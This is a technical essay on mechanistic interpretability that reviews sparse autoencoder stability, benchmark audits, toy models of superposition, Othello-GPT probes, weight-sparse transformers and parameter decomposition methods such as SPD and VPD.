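Anyone who labelled the latent "starts with S" would be right about most words but would have no warning about the exception. Similarly, a latent for dangerous chemicals might not activate on one poison because that poison has its own latent.

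### Removing what the model or the SAE has learned

Researchers can also test SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They had a language model describe what each latent seemed to respond to, then scored each description on how well it predicted the latent's activity in other text.

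In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions scored about the same. In smaller models, the trained version did better. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network received no consistent information about the words.

An SAE can learn a latent for a single word even from a random network, because each word appears in only a small part of any text and the network produces somewhat similar activations each time the word appears. "Responds to this word" is then an accurate description of the latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. SAEs do seem to learn something more abstract from a trained model, but the description scores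 don't reflect this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but stopped part of the SAE from learning. One version froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values. A "soft-frozen" version let them move but kept their cosine similarity to those values at 0.8 or above. The encoder trained normally in both. A third version froze the encoder instead.

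On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones, with description scores averaging 0.88 rather than 0.90. They also did about as well on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Fully frozen decoders did worse on this test, scoring 0.57 to 0.62, while ordinary SAEs scored about 0.73. In one comparison, they also explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for an ordinary SAE. But they nearly matched ordinary SAEs at detecting a known concept with a single latent, perhaps because one of more than 70,000 latents correlated with the concept by chance.

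The soft-frozen SAEs can learn quite a lot, so they are less random than their name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally perpendicular to it. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat them on two of the measures. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than of SAEs.

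Stability distinguishes random networks from trained ones better than the scores of automatic latent descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. If SAEs only imposed arbitrary patterns on whatever they were given, we would expect trained and random networks to have more similar shares of stable latents.

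### SAEBench and its audit

Researchers commonly use SAEBench to compare SAE designs. Its automated tests include description scores, RAVEL, absorption and the detection of known concepts. Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures of general quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

Two of the tests, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), did fail. SCR turns Marks and his colleagues' experiment on gender and professions into a score for how much of a probe's bias disappears when the relevant latents are deleted. TPP trains a probe for each of several categories, such as professions, and deletes the latents that matter most to one of them. A good SAE should let us damage the probe for nurses without damaging the one for lawyers.

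Chanin first ran SCR and TPP five times on the same SAE with different seeds. With 50 latents deleted, the TPP score averaged 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 before we could be confident that the gap wasn't noise. He then tracked SAEs through training and found that, with 500 latents deleted, both scores got worse. Finally, he used artificial data with 16,384 known directions and built a perfect SAE that contained the correct ones. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. At TPP's usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

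The other tests were better but not very precise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each and compared them on 34 measurements. Only seven reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the rest, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

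The most reliable test apart from reconstruction used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 detection tasks, while the older version of this test has only five datasets. More work of a familiar kind, such as adding datasets, may therefore solve some of SAEBench's problems. However, Chanin's artificial data consist of sparse combinations of directions, and real activations may not.

The audit also affects how we read other studies. Ghosh and colleagues found that TPP scores barely changed with the amount of training data, but this means little if TPP doesn't measure quality. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison used tests that did better in the audit. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test.

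### Can better training make SAEs agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think researchers have been too pessimistic. They want every paper on SAEs to report how well separate runs agree, and recommend using that agreement to choose settings. Their measure pairs the latents of two dictionaries and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. After tuning, TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

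The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but 0.51 for the rarest, and about a sixth of all pairs were below 0.58. Above that level, the two latents in a pair usually had descriptions with similar meanings, while in the least similar pairs the two descriptions had almost nothing in common.

The studies also disagree about which designs are most stable. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 experiments, almost no latents in the ReLU SAEs were unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% to 86% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. The studies may disagree because Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency and averaged over all latents, including many rare ones in their ReLU SAEs.

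Song and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that consistency is possible in principle. Roughly, if two SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly with at most K latents at a time, and different sparse codes never give the same activation, then their dictionaries must be the same apart from order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

K × (number of ways to choose K latents from m)²

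examples. For 16,384 latents and a K of only 2, that is about 36 quadrillion. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

More training makes the features more consistent, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues used the same standard for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, they found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the one trained on 500 million. The share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, even though the reconstructions were already close at 5 million. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

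Combining several runs is more promising. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from separately trained SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE contained few unstable latents and reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. The method required extra computing but no new idea of what a feature is, so some of the disagreement between seeds does look like a labour problem.

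### An unstable method or an absent object

Paulo and Belrose conclude that we should treat an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Partial overlap between SAEs is enough for many purposes. A researcher who finds a latent that exposes a flaw in a dataset doesn't need every other SAE to contain it. Song and colleagues accept this for exploration, but they want evidence of stability before anyone relies on latents to verify that a model is safe. A safety team may well be looking for something rare, and rare latents are the least consistent.

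SAEs can disagree even when there are real features to find. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, artificial data contained 80 known directions and the SAE had 160 latents. The learned dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 to each other, because the spare latents let each run represent the same directions differently. The results on random networks also suggest that stable latents reflect something a trained model has learned.

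Agreement between seeds does not show that the latents are right, either. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption causes most of the disagreement, because longer training increases both absorption and agreement. Training rewards every SAE for leaving "snake" out of its latent for words starting with S, so SAEs trained from a hundred seeds could all make the same mistake, and we can recognise it only because we already know how "snake" is spelled.

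## When experiments with known answers settle conceptual disputes

Researchers could recognise absorption because they knew how the words were spelled. They can create the same advantage by studying a system whose design they already know or a small network whose inputs they choose. People who want the field to get on with experiments often cite such cases. They argue that running an experiment forces a researcher to turn a vague question into something measurable, and that the result then shows which distinctions matter.

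Elhage and colleagues took roughly this attitude to the word "feature". They considered three definitions. If any function of the input can be a feature, then "cat plus car" counts as one. If features must be properties that people understand, the definition excludes anything a network learns that people don't yet understand. They worked with the third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. They also warned against committing to a definition too early.

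### Superposition in a toy network

When Elhage and colleagues began, several researchers had suggested superposition as the reason why neurons respond to unrelated things, but the team knew of no clear demonstration that networks do it. They built one by choosing the features themselves. Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of activations, h, and then tries to rebuild it:

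h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error, giving more weight to important features. Each column of W is the vector for one feature, so the researchers could see directly which features the network had kept and which shared dimensions.

With five features and two activations, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never kept more features than they had activations.

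A smaller case, with two equally important features and one activation, shows why sparsity has this effect. Let p be the probability that a feature is present. The network can drop one feature and always output its average value, p/2, for an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can give the two features opposite directions, which works perfectly unless both are present, in which case the activation carries only their difference. With b at zero, the expected squared error of this second option is p²/3.

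| Chance that each feature is present | Error from dropping one feature | Error with opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| About 57% | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Superposition is the better of these two strategies below about 57%. Elhage and colleagues calculated where such switches should happen for different levels of sparsity and importance, then trained ten networks at each setting and saw similar sudden jumps.

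This experiment made a vague idea testable. If the networks had never stored more features than they had activations, the superposition hypothesis would have been seriously weakened. The experiment also identified sparsity as a factor. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later reported that, in a toy model with 1,000 features, the degree of superposition also depends on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights.

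But the experiment couldn't show what a feature is, because the researchers had written the list of features themselves. It also didn't show that superposition explains why neurons in real models respond to several unrelated things. That could also happen if a network had no more features than neurons but stored them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks. Much of the later trouble with SAEs concerns the toy model's built-in assumption that there is a definite list of features to recover.

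### Mine and yours in Othello

Othello is a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called Othello-GPT to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves. The model received only the moves, but the researchers could work out the state of the board after each move and check whether the model's activations encoded it.

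Linear probes gave poor results. Non-linear probes did much better, and edits based on them could change which moves the model made. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes the original probes as 64 small two-layer networks, each of which classified one square as black, white or blank. The model seemed to represent the board without using directions, which would count against the linear representation hypothesis.

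A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the model represented the board linearly after all. The researchers had replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes worked with these labels, and the researchers could control the model's moves by adding vectors to its activations.

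A little algebra shows how changing the labels can make such a difference. Suppose the activations contain one direction for who owns a disc (o is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours") and another for whose turn it is (t is 1 for Black and −1 for White). If we write black as 1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is

c = o × t

A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, a·o + b·t + d. A disc is black when o and t are both 1 or both −1, and the probe's two readings for black discs add up to 2d. A disc is white when o and t have opposite signs, and those two readings also add up to 2d. So no choice of weights can put both black readings above both white ones. A two-layer probe can multiply o and t itself. This is a mild version of the problem Sutter and colleagues identified, in which a powerful map performs part of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

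The researchers needed a new concept in the sense that they had to describe the board differently. More data wouldn't have fixed the linear probe for black and white. The new labels, "mine" and "yours", also suit the task better, because a single rule for legal moves then covers both players. The concept was modest, though. Nobody had to redefine "feature", and an ordinary probing experiment was enough to show which labels were better. A patient researcher might even have found them by trying combinations of the game's few known variables, but nobody has a similar list of variables for language.

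The episode also made the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute. When a linear probe fails, a defender can now reply that the researcher used the wrong labels. That reply was correct for Othello, but unless the allowed labels are limited, it could excuse any failure.

Even a probe trained on the right labels doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could recover the board state from one-layer models, but causal tests suggested that these models didn't use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model did.

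### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, questioned the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data and that large datasets and good algorithms will lead to fundamental insights. This belief is much like the labour view. They pointed out that nobody would be able to tell whether such insights were correct, so they applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level.

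The methods found patterns but didn't recover how the chip processes information. In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for only one of three video games. But these transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as ones that add numbers, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The researchers could measure anything on the chip, so a shortage of data can't explain the methods' failure.

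Critics of current interpretability research cite this study because interpretability researchers also disable parts of a system and see what breaks. They argue that if this method doesn't reveal the structure of a chip that people designed, it may not work on a neural network, whose structure nobody designed. Without the right concepts, researchers could collect such results indefinitely and not know what they mean.

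The objection is strongest against experiments that start without a hypothesis. Someone who already suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could test this by changing the inputs and checking the sum. Causal abstraction is a similar test for networks. The chip study is therefore better evidence that disabling parts won't suggest the right algorithm than that experiments can't confirm a proposed one. The chip's circuits are also the same whichever game is running, because the game's instructions are stored elsewhere, whereas a network's weights contain what it has learned. Disabling parts of a network may therefore reveal more about its behaviour than disabling parts of a chip.

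Even so, the study counts against the view that experiments clear up confusion. Jonas and Kording could see that the methods had failed because they knew the right answer, but they didn't learn from the failure which methods would work.

### A toy model without the phenomenon

Experiments on toy models can also create confusion. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can do simple computations in superposition, such as finding absolute values. Other researchers later defined computation in superposition more precisely as computing more non-linear functions than the network has neurons, given sparse inputs. In early 2025, Braun and colleagues published a network that seemed to learn to do this by itself. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs.

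Without superposition, the obvious strategy is to give 50 of the inputs one neuron each and ignore the rest. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring a ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the error from ignoring half of them averages 1/12, or about 0.083, per input. Braun and colleagues' network achieved an error of about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs alike.

Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs as random directions in a larger space and also passed them straight to the output, along a route called a residual connection. Random directions are only roughly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. The neurons therefore had two jobs, which we can write as a single target for each output:

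yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

The matrix M describes the correction for the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than the obvious strategy. As they increased M from zero, the error fell in proportion, up to a point.

Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection only made training easier. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with the leaks and then moving it to the clean task. If the leaks had only helped it find a clever solution, that solution should have kept working. Instead, the error immediately rose to at least the level of the obvious strategy. The network seems to have gained its advantage by exploiting the leaks, although Bhagat and colleagues didn't fully work out how.

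A commenter on their post suggested that the usual squared error was the wrong loss to train on, because computation in superposition produces many small errors and avoids large ones. Suppose one network makes no error on half its outputs and an error of 1 on the others, while a second makes an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first has the lower average squared error, 0.5 against 0.64. If we take the fourth power instead, the second has the lower average, 0.41 against 0.5.

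In July 2026, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reported that a network trained without the residual connection, on the fourth power of the error, learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input activates its own set of about five to seven neurons, and the output layer identifies the input from the set. Given the list of sets, the researchers needed only three more numbers to build a network whose loss was 13% higher than the trained one's. Other powers above 2 gave the same kind of solution, and the task seems to matter more than the choice of power. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, studied a toy network that computes AND for pairs of inputs and found dense circuits instead of small sets of neurons.

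Researchers resolved this dispute in about a year and a half, mostly with careful controls. They could do so because "more functions than neurons" is a definite claim, and both sides could agree on what a network without superposition would score. They fixed the toy model with an idea about which errors matter, which came from thinking about why the first version had failed.

### Language models that are easier to read

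Networks with 50 neurons are very different from language models. A program called Tracr gets closer by compiling a written algorithm into a transformer's weights, so researchers know how the transformer works. But those weights don't come from training, and trained networks may be organised quite differently. As a compromise, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code but forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron then has only a few connections (in the sparsest models, only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero), which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons. Researchers don't know in advance how these networks work, but it should be easier to find out.

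The researchers tested the sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they fixed as many parts of the model as they could at their average activations without stopping it from doing the task, and called the remaining parts the circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

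Another circuit predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. They also caused errors in the sparse model by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment before the list. Few interpretability explanations have led to such a specific prediction about models other than the one researchers were studying.

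Their other link to dense models is more preliminary. They trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with maps called bridges that translate between sparse and dense activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

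*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result on two of three language tasks but found that the circuits can be misleading. Drori tested the method on a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason for the original model to contain one. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. Disabling many parts of a model at once can apparently create a new mechanism as well as uncover an existing one.

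Drori also used sentences that mention two people and end with "him" or "her", referring to the first. In the examples he used to find circuits, one person was always a man and the other a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by using only the second name and predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, this shortcut gave the wrong pronoun, while the full model gave the right one an average probability of 81%. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 found circuits that did well on the original examples, and many of those circuits used only the shortcut.

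Drori blames the method used to extract circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also set disabled parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, and he thinks using averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues checked that disabling a circuit badly damaged performance, but they acknowledged that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

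Researchers can avoid extracting circuits by studying individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". Suppose setting a weight to zero everywhere raises the studied model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.009, the rule misses 10%. The rule's score is 0.8, the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 on new text and applied to no more than half of that text.

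| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training data. The same automated labour produced over six times as many reliable rules in the sparse model. This fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that automated interpretability lacks good basic units to work with. Better units wouldn't necessarily make everything clear, since most nonzero weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some of the remaining weights may need a richer language for rules, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not their meanings.

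### When toy results transfer

The bracket result is a useful example of how to test whether a mechanism found in a sparse network also exists in dense ones. The researchers used the mechanism to predict a mistake in closing long lists, then saw the same mistake in dense models. If the dense models had closed long lists correctly, that would have been evidence that they count brackets in some other way. The shared mistake doesn't prove that they use the same circuit, since other mechanisms might also struggle with long lists. Bridges between the sparse and dense models could provide stronger evidence if edits to each part of the sparse circuit had the predicted effect in the dense model.

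Superposition is harder to test this way. The toy model implies that features are more likely to share space in a network if they rarely occur together. To check this in a language model, we would need a list of its features that was made without assuming superposition. The weekdays and the Othello board supply small parts of such a list, but nobody has a complete one.

We usually learn more when a method fails on a toy model than when it succeeds. Success may only reflect assumptions built into the toy model, as with artificial benchmarks for SAEs. But if a method can't recover a simple answer under conditions that suit it, we have little reason to trust it on a language model. This makes the repaired 50-neuron network valuable, and its creators plan to use it to test methods that decompose weights.

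Researchers can catch problems early by changing details of a toy model that aren't supposed to matter. If Braun and colleagues' network was really computing in superposition, removing its leaks should have made no difference. In the later version, the result held under several error measures and when the random directions in the larger space were restored. It hasn't yet been tested on networks with several layers.

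Size may be a greater obstacle for the weight-sparse models. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train frontier models this way. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better engineering may reduce the computing power required, but they think removing superposition completely may need further conceptual progress. They accept that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If circuits kept growing with a model's ability even after such improvements, the neat circuits for brackets and quotation marks would be a poor guide to the rest of the network.

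## Decomposing weights instead of activations

Weight-sparse networks are easier to understand, but developers would have to train them specially and at great expense. Parameter decomposition takes an ordinary trained network and splits its weights into components, each of which should do one job. Its basic unit is the mechanism instead of the feature. Lee Sharkey offers this method as a way out of the field's crisis.

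In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) expect that decomposing weights will deal with problems involving feature splitting, features with more than one dimension, and the definition of a feature, which they propose to restate in terms of mechanisms. If these problems came from choosing the wrong unit, they should disappear when researchers decompose weights; otherwise, they will come back in another form.

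A good reason to decompose weights is that they carry out the network's computation, together with the nonlinear steps between them, while activations are only the results. An SAE, which decomposes activations, is a separate network with its own structure, so it can represent activations in ways that have little to do with how the original network works. When researchers recombine components of the weights, they always get valid weights for the original network.

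### The criteria and a small example

The latest version of the method has four criteria:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing the unneeded components leaves the output unchanged, whichever of them we remove and whether we remove them wholly or partly.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Suppose that one step of a network multiplies a pair of activations (x, y) by W = diag(2, 3), which doubles the first and triples the second. We can split W along the axes, so that component A doubles x and component B triples y. Or we can split it along the diagonals:

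P(x, y) = ½(x + y) × (2, 3)

Q(x, y) = ½(x − y) × (2, −3)

A and B add up to W, and so do P and Q. The table shows what each component contributes for two inputs.

| Input | Correct output | A | B | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |

For the input (1, 0), the split along the axes needs only A, while the split along the diagonals needs both P and Q. For (1, 1), the split along the axes needs two components and the split along the diagonals needs one. If a share q of the inputs lies on the axes and the rest lie on the diagonals, the split along the axes needs 2 − q components per input on average, and the split along the diagonals needs 1 + q. The split along the axes therefore needs fewer components if more than half of the inputs lie on the axes, and the two splits tie at exactly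 half.

The right decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, would split this W along the axes whatever the inputs were. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) adds that this method can't identify mechanisms in superposition. But a weight decomposition fitted to one kind of input may have the wrong parts for another. The developers make a similar complaint about activation-based methods, which they say make it hard to predict what a network will do on unfamiliar kinds of input.

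The same example shows why the third criterion requires the network to tolerate every combination of removals. Suppose we decompose W into A, B, P, Q and a fifth component, −W, which keeps the total equal to W. We could claim that (1, 0) needs only A and (1, 1) needs only P. If we remove everything else, both outputs are correct. But if we leave P in for the input (1, 0), the output becomes (3, 1.5), so the third criterion rules this decomposition out. Without that criterion, a researcher could invent a separate component for every example in the training data and learn nothing about the network.

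These criteria do remove one difficulty with features, since researchers don't have to choose a basis before they start. If we rewrite the activations in new coordinates and convert the components to match, ablating (removing) any component has the same effect as before, and each input needs the same number of components.

### Attribution-based and stochastic decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which also contained the 50-neuron network that later turned out to rely on leaks. APD splits a network's weights into components, which it trains to be simple and to add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the k components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce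 the original output.

APD was impractical for large networks because every component took up as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings. Researchers had to choose k in advance, though they rarely know how many mechanisms a real network uses at a time. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from Bushnaq and colleagues, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far its input points in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. A, B, P and Q are examples. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the whole matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

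SPD replaces the choice of k with a causal importance value, g, for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 1 means that the network needs the subcomponent, and 0 means that it can do without it. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. A small auxiliary network predicts g for every subcomponent.
2. The method draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and computes a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r.
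3. It multiplies the subcomponents by their masks, adds them up and runs the network with the resulting weights.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network to bring the output closer to the original, while also penalising high importance values.

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The penalty, called the minimality loss, is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is positive. It pushes every importance value g towards zero, and a value stays high only if removing its subcomponent would damage the output.

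SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model tested, including two that were very hard for APD. Success on another of the models, the 50-neuron network, is weaker evidence because its mechanism is disputed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers, including a single layer of GPT-2 and a toy model that continues repeated sequences.

### Choosing the worst ablations

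Random masks can miss serious faults because the errors from many subcomponents tend to cancel. Suppose 100 subcomponents are judged unneeded, but half of them each raise the score of the correct next word by 0.1 and the other half each lower it by 0.1. With all of them in place, the effects cancel. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.3. But removing only the subcomponents that raise the score lowers it by 5.

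Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report running into this problem when they tried to decompose language models. When they trained with random masks alone, they could find combinations of ablations that made the output worse than random guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging masks during training.

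An unrestricted optimiser would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, circuits that are irrelevant to an input still add a little noise, as the 100 subcomponents do. We would normally say that the network isn't using these circuits, but an optimiser can always find ablations that turn their noise into a large error. The team's evaluations therefore apply the same masks to a whole batch of texts, so that the optimiser finds systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in a single text.

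VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that combine unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each on a separate set of 250 tokens. If we split it into two, the total number of uses is still 500, so the minimality loss doesn't change. The new penalty multiplies each subcomponent's uses by log₂(1 + uses). For the combined subcomponent, this gives 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484. For the two separate ones, it gives 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,986, so training favours the split.

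### Results on a language model

The team trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then decomposed the 24 matrices that contain about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, the model needed 205 of these for each token.

The original model had a loss of 2.71 on unseen text. With every subcomponent switched on, the loss was 2.72. With only those whose importance was above zero, it rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the altered model performed as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. The comparison is rough because training may have been more efficient for one model than the other.

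The decomposition only partly meets the third criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved when the optimiser had more steps to find damaging ablations. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They note that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore very important.

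The experiment mainly compared VPD with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but are trained to reproduce a neuron layer's output from its input. The team replaced all four of the model's neuron layers at once and measured the increase in loss. When each method had its usual training, VPD increased loss less than transcoders of similar sparsity did, under three ways of counting active parts.

That comparison favoured VPD because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the team trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer outperformed them. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace a single layer.

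| Method | Tested as in training | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations that include earlier transcoders' errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four together |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD when the test matched their training, but they did much worse when it didn't. They seem to have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which lowers the loss without reproducing what each layer does. VPD's steady results are better evidence of faithfulness than its lead in the first comparison.

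The team also tested whether a language model could spot the odd one out among examples that activated a subcomponent or latent. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than those trained on the final output, but only after the team ignored importance values below 0.1. VPD's subcomponents therefore don't seem much easier to interpret individually.

### Feature splitting and repeatability

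The results on feature splitting are more impressive. The team gave VPD half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each time, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (by a slightly stricter count than the one that gave 9,972), and sparsity and reconstruction barely changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents as their dictionaries grew, roughly in line with dictionary size.

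The third criterion explains why. If VPD split a subcomponent into several specialised ones and used one at a time, the others would count as unneeded, and the random masks would often leave them switched on. With their contributions added, the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

A second measurement is weaker evidence that VPD avoids splitting than the steady number of subcomponents in use. The team counted subcomponents or latents from two decompositions as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In one comparison, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, while only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one match in the largest. But VPD's subcomponents differ a lot between runs anyway, so many of them may have had no match at all.

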